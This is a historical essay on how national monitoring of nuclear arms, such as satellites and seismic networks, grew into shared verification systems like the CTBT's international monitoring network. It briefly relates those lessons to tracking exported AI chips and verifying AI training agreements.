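# How national monitoring systems became shared arms-control verification, and what follows for AI chips

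## National monitoring and shared verification

Arms-control verification means checking whether states are keeping an agreement to limit or give up weapons. A state can do this alone, with satellites, seismometers and aircraft that it owns and whose results it keeps to itself, or the parties can do it together, with agreed instruments, data or rules that are open to all. Two of the best-known shared systems use methods that states first used on their own to monitor one another. One is the worldwide network of monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), a 1996 ban on all nuclear explosions that has not entered into force. The other is the Open Skies treaty, whose members may photograph one another's territory from the air.

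*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations research institute UNIDIR and the London verification centre VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties are complying. Monitoring is only the gathering part. For example, a seismometer can record a tremor, but somebody still has to decide whether a bomb caused it.

The obvious purpose of verification is to detect violations early enough for the other parties to act. Deterrence can work with less capable instruments. A government considering cheating cannot know whether it will be caught, so even a system that would miss some violations can discourage it, especially if the system draws on several independent sources. Verification also lets a state that complies show that it does, openly and continuously, which UNIDIR and VERTIC treat as a purpose in its own right.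 A rival's secret satellite does this badly because it may satisfy the rival but gives the observed state nothing to show anyone else.

### National technical means

For much of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other with their own instruments. In May 1972 they signed the two agreements known as SALT I: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side two missile-defence sites, and an Interim Agreement on long-range missiles. The agreements called these instruments "national technical means". The term covers any monitoring instrument that a state owns and runs itself, including ground stations and aircraft, but in 1972 it mostly meant satellites. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, both governments had by then flown reconnaissance satellites for over a decade, and neither discussed them in public.

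The American programme had its first success in August 1960 with CORONA, a satellite that photographed Soviet territory and sent the film back to Earth in a capsule. Its pictures showed buildings, submarines and tanks but little technical detail. From 1963 a second satellite, GAMBIT, photographed a small number of targets in more detail. By 1968 American analysts trusted the coverage enough to report that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year, reasoning that CORONA would have photographed them.

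*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) credits satellites with the success of the SALT I talks, since similar talks on a freeze had failed in 1964, before the United States could monitor Soviet weapons for itself. The paper also cites the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which limited battleships but provided for no inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies and newspapers could hardly miss one.

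Monitoring of this kind works only while the other side tolerates it. An opponent can attack a satellite or build a roof over a missile silo. *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987) describes an early Soviet campaign at the United Nations to have reconnaissance satellites declared illegal. The objections stopped in September 1963, by which time the Soviet Union apparently had its own. In October 1970, during the SALT talks, the Soviet Union tested anti-satellite weapons.

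Article XII of the ABM Treaty dealt with both dangers. Each party was to use its national technical means in line with international law, and neither was to interfere with the other's means or impede them by deliberate concealment. The Interim Agreement contained the same clause. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, counts the two as the first arms-control agreements to protect monitoring satellites. The ban on concealment did not require either party to change existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could continue to do so.

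Each side kept its own satellites and photographs and drew its own conclusions. The two sides shared little beyond a promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring and a joint Standing Consultative Commission, which NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative) describes as the place for compliance issues and ambiguous situations.

### Why states want more, and why they resist

Satellites cannot detect everything a treaty might limit. In the 1980s the superpowers negotiated over intermediate-range missiles, which satellites alone could not count because their mobile launchers were small and could move at night. Underground nuclear tests had been hard to verify too. In 1963 seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake, so a complete test ban seemed to need on-site inspections, in which inspectors visit the site of a suspected violation. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington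 asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a technical expert and that each was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

A state may also hold good evidence that it cannot use. In May 1969 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, sent senior officials a top-secret proposal for an openly acknowledged satellite whose only purpose would be to verify an arms agreement. If a secret satellite detected a violation, the open one would give Washington a basis for a challenge. According to The Space Review, the government did not take up the idea, and the dilemma behind it never went away. The intelligence agencies wanted to hide the satellites, but Congress and the public had to know the satellites existed to be reassured by them.

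Countries without satellites were even worse off. According to Dorn, Australia complained in 1979 that strategic nuclear weapons endangered every state, while only the states that owned them could check on one another.

Fear of spying, however, has made states resist shared verification. When President Eisenhower proposed mutual overflights in 1955, Khrushchev accused the West of wanting "to plant nests of spies in our country under the guise of national inspectors". Democracies have had similar fears. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspection because it would expose how far Britain's stocks of war material had run down. The First Lord called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and the worry was that France would learn of the shortage and stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

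Coe and Vaynman put the two pressures into one model. A state that has made a deal considers arming in secret. In any one period the attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side notices it with probability τ, which measures how good the monitoring is. Write *G* for what the cheat gains from being newly armed, compared with what it gets once the deal has collapsed; *S* for the total benefit of having a deal at all; and δ for the weight that states give to the next period. When the watching state relies on its own monitoring, a deal can hold exactly when

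δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward for compliance multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the new weapon becomes visible or because monitors detect the attempt. Better monitoring raises only the left-hand side, so no deal holds below a minimum τ.

If satellites and spies do not reach that minimum, the watching state needs inspectors or some other access, which raises τ. If inspectors could learn only whether the other side was cheating, some level of openness short of perfect would always be enough. But inspectors learn other things too, and past a certain level of openness the watching state does better by exploiting what it has learned, through an attack or a well-aimed build-up of its own, than by keeping the deal. No deal is possible if that level is below the minimum needed to detect cheating.

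The treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can balance transparency against secrecy. Washington first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the permitted missiles' technical details. In the model's terms, the new plan provided enough transparency while exposing far fewer secrets.

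The evidence for Coe and Vaynman's model has limits. They chose their cases for variety rather than at random, and their early Cold War sources include far more American documents than Soviet ones. The missile treaty is probably their best case because the weapons stayed much the same while the inspection plan changed. But the Soviet leadership also changed, so the treaty cannot be attributed entirely to the sensor.

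An outside body could in principle escape the dilemma by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust it to report any cheating it found and to keep everything else secret. In the 1990s, Iraq had reason to doubt that UN inspectors would keep its secrets, because the CIA reportedly penetrated their teams.

### Four questions

The UN General Assembly agreed in 1978 that parties should take part in verification "directly or through the United Nations system", which leaves nearly everything open. "Shared" can mean several different things, and it helps to put the same four questions to every case:

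1. Who owns and runs the instrument?
2. Who certifies it?
3. Who receives the data?
4. Who judges what the data show?

Whoever owns and runs an instrument decides where it points and whether it is switched on. Certification is a formal check, by an international body or by the parties jointly, that the instrument meets the agreed specification and does no more than the specification allows. The second requirement matters as much as the first. The missile-plant sensor, for example, was acceptable because of the limits on what it could detect.

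Shared verification requires deciding who receives the data and whether the data are raw or already interpreted. When France proposed an international satellite agency, the United States objected that control of the data and access to them would be an "intractable issue". It added that interpreting such data was very complex and might depend on information from many other sources.

That last objection is about judgement, and it has some force. By the late 1960s American intelligence analysts had concluded that a Soviet air-defence missile, the SA-5, was not a defence against ballistic missiles, but some people in the US military went on arguing that an upgrade could make it one. Both groups worked for the same government and had access to American intelligence, so two hostile governments may also disagree about what a photograph shows.

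An invented example shows how the four can be separated. Two neighbours, Northland and Southland, agree not to send tanks through the mountain pass between them. Northland sets up a camera on its own side of the border, pointing at the road through the pass. Its engineers test the camera, its defence ministry receives the film, and its analysts decide what the film shows. One night the camera records a long, low shape under a tarpaulin. Northland announces a violation. Southland replies that the shape was a combine harvester, and no third country can tell who is right.

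If Northland and Southland share only ownership of the camera, a mixed crew runs it at joint expense, but Northland alone approves the equipment, receives the film and reads it. Southland knows that nobody has pointed the camera at its barracks, but it still has not seen the picture.

The two countries could also share only the certification. The camera is again Northland's, but before it is installed, Southland's engineers take it apart, confirm that it can tell a tank from a lorry and cannot read a number plate, and help seal the case. This gives Southland less reason to fear the camera, but it still has no more say about the harvester than before.

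If the neighbours share only the data, Northland runs a camera that nobody else has examined and sends Southland a copy of every frame. Southland can use the frames as evidence, but it cannot rule out that Northland doctored them. Southland also learns what the camera misses, which Northland may not want it to know.

Finally, Northland might keep control of its camera, tests and film, but let a panel from both countries decide whether a violation took place. The panel would see only the frames Northland chose to show it, so even fair members would have no way to check the evidence. Diplomats could call any of these four versions joint monitoring, so Southland should ask which one they mean.

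### Why the question has returned

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have kept evading the rules. By one estimate, cited in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), over 450,000 chips reached China in 2024 and 2025. Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require a mechanism to show whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The act would create a national system for enforcing a national rule, with the mechanism chosen by the Commerce Department, as Rehman reads it in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Researchers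 have also asked whether similar tools could one day serve a treaty. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examined mechanisms built into chips as a way to verify rules on training AI models. It concluded that the foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control had managed, but only with substantial preparation, including inspection methods that protect secrets and that engineers had yet to develop. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare their largest training runs in advance and a secretariat run by both governments receives the records.

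## The 1958 plan for international control posts and the national networks built instead

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva and designed a worldwide network of monitoring stations to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Their governments never built it, and the United States funded its own networks instead. The 1963 treaty left each party to monitor the others with its own instruments.

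Underground tests were the hardest to monitor. A bomb exploded in the air gives off radioactive debris, a pressure wave and a radio pulse. Underwater instruments can detect even a small explosion in the ocean from 10,000 km away. But a bomb buried deep enough may produce only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The fastest seismic wave is the P-wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. If enough stations record when it arrives, a seismologist can work out where it started. Working out what caused it is harder. In 1958 the experts accepted only one method, which was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. An explosion pushes rock outward on every side, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other,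 pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations.

A clear downward movement at one station therefore showed that the event was an earthquake. Recording only upward movements was much weaker evidence of an explosion, because some stations might have missed downward ones. The ground is never quite still, and a weak P-wave often grows out of this background noise so gradually that nobody can tell which way the ground first moved. Small explosions make weak waves, and small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so a ban that covered smaller bombs meant having to distinguish explosions from earthquakes in many more events, with worse evidence.

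The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, RAINIER, a 1.7-kiloton bomb that the United States had set off in Nevada on 19 September 1957. It was the first test to keep all its radioactive products underground. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that no station more than 400 km away had detected it. After scientists protested, the Commission raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording made in Alaska. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the larger figure was also misleading, because the Alaskan recording contained many other signals of about the same size within 24 hours. Only someone who already knew when the bomb had gone off would have had a reason to pick out its signal.

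### The Geneva plan

The Conference of Experts ran from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought that existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. The Western delegation objected that most of those stations could be rigged. A crew could switch a few wires to make an upward first movement of the ground look downward, which would make a bomb look like an earthquake.

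Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 posts, if five stations had to record a clear first movement for each event. The Soviet delegation called that number unacceptable. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, then proposed a system designed for five kilotons, and both sides recommended a version of it.

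The plan called for 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Each land post would have about ten seismometers and instruments to detect sound, radio signals and radioactive debris. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's CIA account of the conference, says that each post might need about 30 specialists plus support staff, and that 15 to 20 of the posts would be in the Soviet Union. The system was supposed to identify at least 90% of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more, but only a small percentage at one kiloton. At five kilotons or more, the Soviet experts expected about 20 unidentified events a year and the Americans about 100.

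Inspectors would have to visit some of those sites to look for fresh tunnels or signs of a test crew, and might need to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. The experts agreed on the instruments but did not settle who would judge the evidence and send inspectors. The Western delegation wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet delegation wanted a control commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

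Even so, Scoville thought the Soviet side had conceded a lot. It had accepted inspection in principle, many staffed posts, and foreign observers on Soviet air-sampling flights. It had also pressed for a system that worked for one-kiloton explosions, which a government planning to cheat would hardly have wanted.

### One set of data, two conclusions

New data soon called the agreement's estimates into question. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, in a series called HARDTACK II. American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts in January 1959 that the Geneva system would reach its 90% target only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year, rather than 20 to 100, would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. He estimated that 100 to 500 of them would be in the Soviet Union and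 China. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, it was apparent that the true number for those two countries was about zero.

Another American finding was worse for the plan. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity would produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. A US government panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely. The Soviet delegates asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

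Scientists from both sides met again in November and December 1959. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, went through the verbatim records and found them arguing over nearly everything, including whether the American seismographs were good enough to count. The most important disagreement was about how strong a signal a bomb of a given size would produce. With *M* for seismic magnitude and *Y* for yield in kilotons, the two sides drew different lines through data from the same explosions:

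American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

At one kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. The difference mattered for monitoring because the American figure implied 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton bomb, and the Soviet figure 3,000. The Soviet average was higher partly because the Soviet scientists left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 km from the explosion, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves.

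A relation published in 1981 gives a magnitude of 3.92 for a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada, about halfway between the American and Soviet estimates if the magnitude scales are comparable. The figure for the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is 4.45, because an explosion of the same size produces stronger waves there. Even the Soviet estimate was therefore too pessimistic about detecting explosions in the territory that worried Washington most. Nobody could have shown this in 1959, because the Soviet Union had not yet tested a nuclear bomb underground.

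Barth writes that each scientist's position in the end matched his nationality. He found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had instructions to disagree. Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of a test ban, helped present the cavity theory.

### Three inspections or seven

In 1960 the United States asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. The American negotiator Arthur Dean later explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963) that Washington wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had claimed that their country had no more than 60 such events a year, which gave 12 inspections. With 100 events the number would be 20.

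This complicates Daley's point that the rival quotas were political judgements. Scientists supplied the number of events, and better earthquake records were lowering it, but no seismologist could explain why inspecting one event in five was enough and one in ten was not.

In the autumn of 1962 Dean told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that the United States might come down to between eight and ten inspections. Kuznetsov offered two or three. Dean answered that this meant one, because the United States would never dare to use its last inspection. Khrushchev nevertheless believed that Dean had mentioned a number between two and four, and Kennedy (1963) corrected him in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. Khrushchev replied that he considered inspection unnecessary and had offered two or three only to get an agreement, so a lower count of earthquakes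 was unlikely to change his number.

The West lowered its request to seven inspections on 1 April 1963 and also asked for seven automatic seismic stations, according to an official history held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). The Soviet Union continued to offer three stations and did not raise its offer of inspections.

By then the stations had become much less international. A Western draft treaty of August 1962 relied mainly on posts that each country would own and staff, with an international commission setting standards for their calibration and operation. Later that year the Soviet Union proposed sealed automatic stations, known as "black boxes". American and Soviet scientists had suggested the idea at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings on disarmament. Kennedy complained that the three sites the Soviet Union offered lay outside the areas with the most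 earthquakes. He also wanted American or international observers to visit the stations with portable seismometers.

In July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. When the negotiators met in Moscow, he withdrew his offer of inspections. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, the American and British envoys said they would still prefer a complete ban but would accept one covering three environments, without inspection, as a first step. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It did not mention verification, because the parties assumed national technical means would be enough. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

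### What the United States built

The American networks began as an attempt to rescue the Geneva plan. The 1958 conference had recommended new instruments for the world's existing earthquake stations. In January 1959 Berkner's panel urged installing them within a year, "even if it must be done unilaterally by the U.S." (State Department, *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*).

Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. The panel recommended about $18 million a year, and the government provided it through Vela Uniform, a Defense Department research programme. The programme had spent about $450 million by 1970, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna's *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*.

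Some of this money paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, with about 125 stations in more than 60 countries. The stations recorded continuously in the same format, so seismologists could compare a tremor's traces from different continents, and the results helped establish the theory of plate tectonics. The network served its original purpose almost at once, when six of its stations detected the first Soviet underground nuclear test on 11 October 1961.

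Vela Uniform also paid for seismic arrays, which are groups of seismometers connected to one centre. A wave from a distant explosion reaches each seismometer at a slightly different time, so analysts shift the recordings to line up the wave and add them together. The signal grows in proportion to the number of instruments, while random noise grows only with the square root of that number. Going from ten seismometers to a hundred should therefore improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Berkner's panel expected a factor of only 1.5 to 2.5 in practice, presumably because instruments packed into a 3 km by 3 km square pick up some of the same noise.

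The United States built an array in Montana, with 525 sensors spread over 200 km, and then looked for a site closer to the Soviet Union. Norway's geology was good for recording Soviet tests. Under an agreement signed on 15 June 1968, the United States paid to build and run an array in south-eastern Norway. Norway's defence research establishment built it, with 22 groups of seismometers in an area about 110 km across. In 1970 Norway's research council set up NORSAR to operate it.

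NORSAR was between a national system and a shared one. Norwegians ran the instruments, and the agreement allowed them to share the data openly. Its scientists later helped the Group of Scientific Experts design an international network. But the United States funded the array, and in 1976 it told the Norwegians it planned to shrink it because U.S. research priorities had changed.

### Technical or political failure?

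Ringdal and his co-authors, all NORSAR scientists, write that the 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the science needed to verify a ban on them did not yet exist. GNOME, an American test in December 1961, illustrates the difficulty. It was a three-kiloton explosion about 350 metres below New Mexico, but analysts estimated its depth from the seismic data at 130 km, far too deep for any bomb, and so would have classified it as an earthquake. They also misjudged its location, so under rules the Soviet Union had proposed, inspectors would have had no right to visit the actual site.

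Richards and Zavales think that American advisers underestimated what seismology could do. The first-movement test did turn out to be unreliable, but researchers found a better one that uses surface waves, which spread along the ground. Earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions with P-waves of the same size. By the late 1960s, even without the Geneva posts, seismologists could monitor underground tests about as well as Washington had wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales estimate that the full Geneva network would have lowered the monitoring limit by one unit of magnitude, to signals ten times weaker.

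That estimate draws on knowledge that nobody had in 1963, so it cannot show that Kennedy's advisers were wrong to hesitate. But they had some grounds for optimism, because Berkner's panel had named surface waves as a promising method in January 1959.

The political explanation relies less on hindsight. Khrushchev's quota did not depend on the number of earthquakes. Kennedy probably could not have won enough Senate votes for a complete ban, even if the two leaders had agreed on a quota. When Kennedy sent the seismologist Frank Press to Moscow in July 1963, the Soviet hosts said their seismologists were all out of town or otherwise unavailable.

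The United States first insisted on inspections because of technical doubts about verification, but those doubts do not explain why a complete ban took until 1996, long after seismologists had resolved many of them. In 1982 the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden argued in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* that the technical means to police a ban already existed, even for very small explosions, and that "the issues to be resolved are political".

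## The Group of Scientific Experts and its three global tests

By the time Sykes and Evernden called the remaining issues political, seismologists from both sides of the Cold War had been meeting in Geneva for six years to design an international system for monitoring a test ban. They belonged to the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), which worked from 1976 to 1996 and tried out its design in three global tests. Governments appointed the members and kept control of their own seismometers, but the group wanted every participant to receive the data.

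### A mandate without commitments

The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, had consulted seismologists only at occasional meetings. After one of these, in July 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that such meetings would produce nothing concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from the diplomats, as Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story*. Rodolfo Console attended the 1973 meeting for Italy and later joined the group.

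Sweden formally proposed the group on 22 April 1976. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1976) contains the draft terms of reference. The experts would specify a global network of existing and planned stations, the data they should supply, the links to carry it, and the procedures for analysing it at data centres. They would also estimate what the system could detect and identify, but would not judge whether it was good enough to verify a test ban, which governments would decide for themselves. A state could take part without accepting that the system was adequate.

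These terms suited governments that doubted whether anyone could verify a ban. Britain's delegate, Mark Allen, told the same meeting that there was an "area of darkness" below a magnitude of a little over 4, where seismologists could hardly ever tell a bomb from an earthquake. He thought an explosion of up to 50 kilotons might be that faint in some circumstances, and concluded that national seismic networks could not verify a complete ban. He still supported the Swedish proposal because cooperation might make larger events easier to identify.

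The conference established the group on 22 July 1976. According to Console's list of participants, the Soviet Union and most of its allies did not attend the first session that August, but they attended at least one of the next three. Countries outside the conference could also take part, including Norway, whose seismologist Frode Ringdal served as the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years.

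Dahlman (2013) writes in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* that the group had to limit itself to seismology for political reasons. This made its task narrower than the 1958 conference's and left a gap, because seismic waves can show that an explosion took place but not that it was nuclear.

The GSE had only two chairmen, both Swedish. Ulf Ericsson led it until his death in November 1982, and Dahlman took over in February 1983. Chairs of international bodies usually rotate, and the diplomats who later negotiated the treaty had to refill every post each calendar year. Dahlman credits the GSE's unusual independence with keeping its work consistent, although the experts met for only about four weeks a year. He also stresses that their work did not commit anyone to start negotiations. The group continued its work after separate test-ban talks between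 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union in the late 1970s produced no treaty.

### From readings to recordings

The group's first report, in March 1978, described a network of more than 50 stations. Each day, analysts at a station would go through its seismograms by eye and measure the signals they found. The country's national data centre would put the measurements into a standard format and send them by telex over the World Meteorological Organization's network. International data centres would then work out which signals came from the same earthquake or explosion, calculate where and when it happened, and send the results to all participants.

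The group called these measurements Level I data. In an invented example, a station might report that a P-wave arrived at 04:12:07 and moved the ground by 15 nanometres, with 0.8 seconds between peaks. A few lines of such numbers fit easily into a telex message. Level II data are mainly the recordings themselves (waveforms). They take up far more space, so under the 1978 plan a centre would request them only for events of particular interest.

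Level II data also let other countries check far more. A Level I report contains only what the national analysts noticed and chose to pass on. With the waveform, a foreign seismologist can repeat the measurement, look for signals that the analysts missed, and study the shape of the wave for signs of an explosion. A government that supplied waveforms therefore gave up some control over how others interpreted its data.

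The first global test used only Level I data. From 15 October to 14 December 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries sent their readings at telex speeds to experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Most of the events were natural earthquakes. Ringdal and colleagues write that the test provided valuable experience but showed that the group had more work to do on equipment and standardisation.

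By then some countries could have gone further, but the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to move in small steps. In 1984 the third report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) summarised national studies on exchanging Level II data. The following year a new Norwegian array was sending its complete recordings to three American centres by satellite.

Soviet policy changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador in Geneva, Victor Israelyan, suggested making much more use of digital recording and sending waveforms to the international centres. The USSR put this offer in writing on 15 August in a two-page paper, *Seismic verification of the non-conducting of nuclear tests* (1986). The group had agreed in July to hold a large experiment with Level II data. Baroness Young told the British House of Lords that other countries had prevented agreement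 on the group's future at earlier meetings, and that the Soviet statement had "removed an important block" (Hansard, 1986).

That summer, American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site under a private agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Soviet members of the GSE, who had not attended technical workshops outside Geneva for many years, began to travel again. In May 1987 several Soviet experts visited NORSAR, where Ringdal worked. Among them was Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy. A Norwegian diplomat heard him tell his colleagues in Russian that the new array was "amazing".

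### Four centres and four lists

The second global test ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991 and covered 42 consecutive days of data. Thirty-four countries contributed 60 stations, 12 of them arrays. Canberra joined Moscow, Stockholm and Washington as the fourth experimental centre, and high-speed links connected the four. The link between Moscow and Washington went into service a week after the test began.

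In August the group gave its preliminary results to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), as the Geneva forum was by then called. The national data centres had sent about 500 megabytes of readings and waveforms, which a single telex line running at 80 bits a second would have taken about 19 months to carry. The waveforms were useful because analysts at the international centres found several hundred additional signals in those they had requested.

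Much else needed work. About a fifth of the signal reports arrived late, and the centres left more than half of the reported signals unmatched to any event. About half the stations were in or around Europe, so the bulletins contained many quarry blasts and small rock bursts, while Africa and South America had sparse coverage. Many larger earthquakes appeared in the wrong places, away from tectonic plate boundaries. The group also acknowledged that it had not yet studied how to identify the source of a signal, although this had been part of its task since 1976.

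The four centres also produced different lists of events. They compared their lists every day and took turns issuing a combined bulletin. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had been on all four lists, and about 60% had been on at least three. The group could not yet fully explain the differences and left them for further study.

Having several centres helped politically, because neither Washington nor Moscow had to rely on the other's analysis. But it meant doing the same work four times and then reconciling the results, and it was expensive for the host countries. Norway could not afford a centre. According to Ringdal and colleagues, the 1991 test confirmed that the eventual system should have only one centre. Access to waveforms probably made a single centre easier to accept, since a government that doubted its results could reanalyse the recordings.

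### One centre in Virginia

The United States offered to host the single centre in Arlington, Virginia. The centre began regular operation in January 1995, while diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the test-ban treaty. Primary stations sent it their recordings continuously, and auxiliary stations supplied data on request to help locate events more accurately. Software at the centre now detected the signals in the continuous recordings, a job the 1978 plan had given to national analysts. Countries could still submit supplementary findings from their own networks.

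The software had to identify which of thousands of signals came from the same event. The traditional method started with a trial location and searched for signals that fitted it. In 1989 NORSAR's scientists developed an alternative called generalized beamforming, which starts with a grid of possible locations (2,562 in the global version). For each point, a computer calculates when waves from an event there would reach each station and checks whether the stations detected anything at those times. If enough detections match, the program declares an event.

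The US Defense Department's research agency paid a contractor to extend this method from northern Europe to the whole world. The US Air Force's monitoring centre, which served as the American national data centre, also used the resulting software. The national and international systems therefore shared some analytical tools, though they kept separate staff and the Americans also had other intelligence sources.

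The United States paid for the Arlington centre, which had about 50 full-time employees and cost an estimated $30 million a year. About ten people from other countries worked there for parts of the test. The GSE set the guidelines and supervised the work from Geneva, and experts who did not run the system evaluated its performance. By the time the centre closed, its reviewed bulletins contained 99,212 events, or about 53 a day.

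Figures for the size of the network vary because some count the planned stations and others count the stations that took part. NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) gives both figures for the first year, when the network was still smaller than planned.

| Stage | Countries | Primary stations | Auxiliary stations | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Planned network, August 1994 | not given | 58 | 93 | Console |
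| General design | not given | about 50 | 100–150 | NORSAR |
| In operation, early 1996 | 45 | 42 | 85 | NORSAR |
| In operation, March 2000 | 60 | 43 | 90 | Ringdal and colleagues |

Recruiting countries took much longer than the organisers had expected, and many newcomers needed money or technical help from other participants. In regions with good coverage, the network detected and located events about as well as theory predicted. Elsewhere, its performance still largely had to be estimated. The organisers wanted to locate any event on land to within 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty would later allow inspectors to search, but this required much more calibration. Data authentication, cryptographic proof that a recording came from a given instrument and that nobody had altered it in transit, also needed more development and testing.

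### From Arlington to Vienna

The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996. The following spring, the new organisation's Preparatory Commission began building the permanent monitoring system in Vienna. The Arlington centre stayed open until early 2000, so participating stations could keep sending it data while the Commission prepared to take over.

The United States gave the permanent centre in Vienna the software and its documentation, which became the centre's first system for processing seismic data. Console describes a series of software releases that ended in early 2002, so the transfer continued for about two years after Arlington closed. By then the prototype was also handling data from the treaty's other monitoring methods.

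Many of the people moved as well. Bernt Hokland, NORSAR's chief seismic analyst, spent eight months in Arlington in 1995 and later worked in Vienna for seven years as a lead analyst. According to the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation, Dahlman led the Preparatory Commission's working group on verification from 1996 to 2006. The organisation in Vienna therefore had staff and advisers who already knew the system and its weaknesses.

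The United States owned the prototype, which could have given it lasting control over the shared system. The handover reduced that risk, although the permanent centre still started with software that an American contractor had written for the US government. By then, foreign scientists had at least had five years to use the software and compare its results with their own.

### The group and the end of the Cold War

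The main accounts of the GSE come from participants. Dahlman, its chairman for thirteen years, argues that the group proved the value of doing technical work before political negotiations begin. He also says the group's formal link to the Geneva conference encouraged governments to pay for stations and tests. That is plausible, since participation in the third test was voluntary and depended on national funding, but he had a stake in the conclusion.

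Ringdal was just as closely involved, yet he and his co-authors put more weight on politics. They attribute the favourable conditions for treaty negotiations partly to the end of the Cold War and to decisions to stop testing, by the Soviet Union in 1990 and by the United States and Britain in 1992. They also think the political climate and the trust that had grown within the group helped the third test succeed.

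The Group of Scientific Experts had a basic design for stations, data exchange and international centres by 1978, but it did not get agreement on a large waveform experiment until 1986, when a new Soviet leadership changed its position. Full treaty negotiations started only in 1994. The wait for better computers and communications explains part of the delay, since the 1978 system could not have handled continuous recordings from dozens of stations. It does not explain why the earlier disagreement about the group's future ended so quickly in July 1986.

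The group had more influence once the talks began. In December 1993 the Geneva conference decided to take its work into account, and three months later members of the group presented their plans for the third test to the negotiators. The treaty's list of 50 primary seismic stations drew largely on stations in that test. The negotiators also adopted the plan for the data centre, and Ringdal and colleagues say this saved a significant amount of money.

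The treaty's other monitoring methods offer a rough comparison. Governments had little shared experience of detecting radioactive particles and gases, underwater sound or very low-frequency sound in the air, so experts at the talks first had to agree on what these methods could do. They did, and all three went into the treaty, so a method could be included without years of joint testing. Negotiators left out satellite monitoring, which also lacked such tests, but its high cost and limited coverage were enough to explain that decision.

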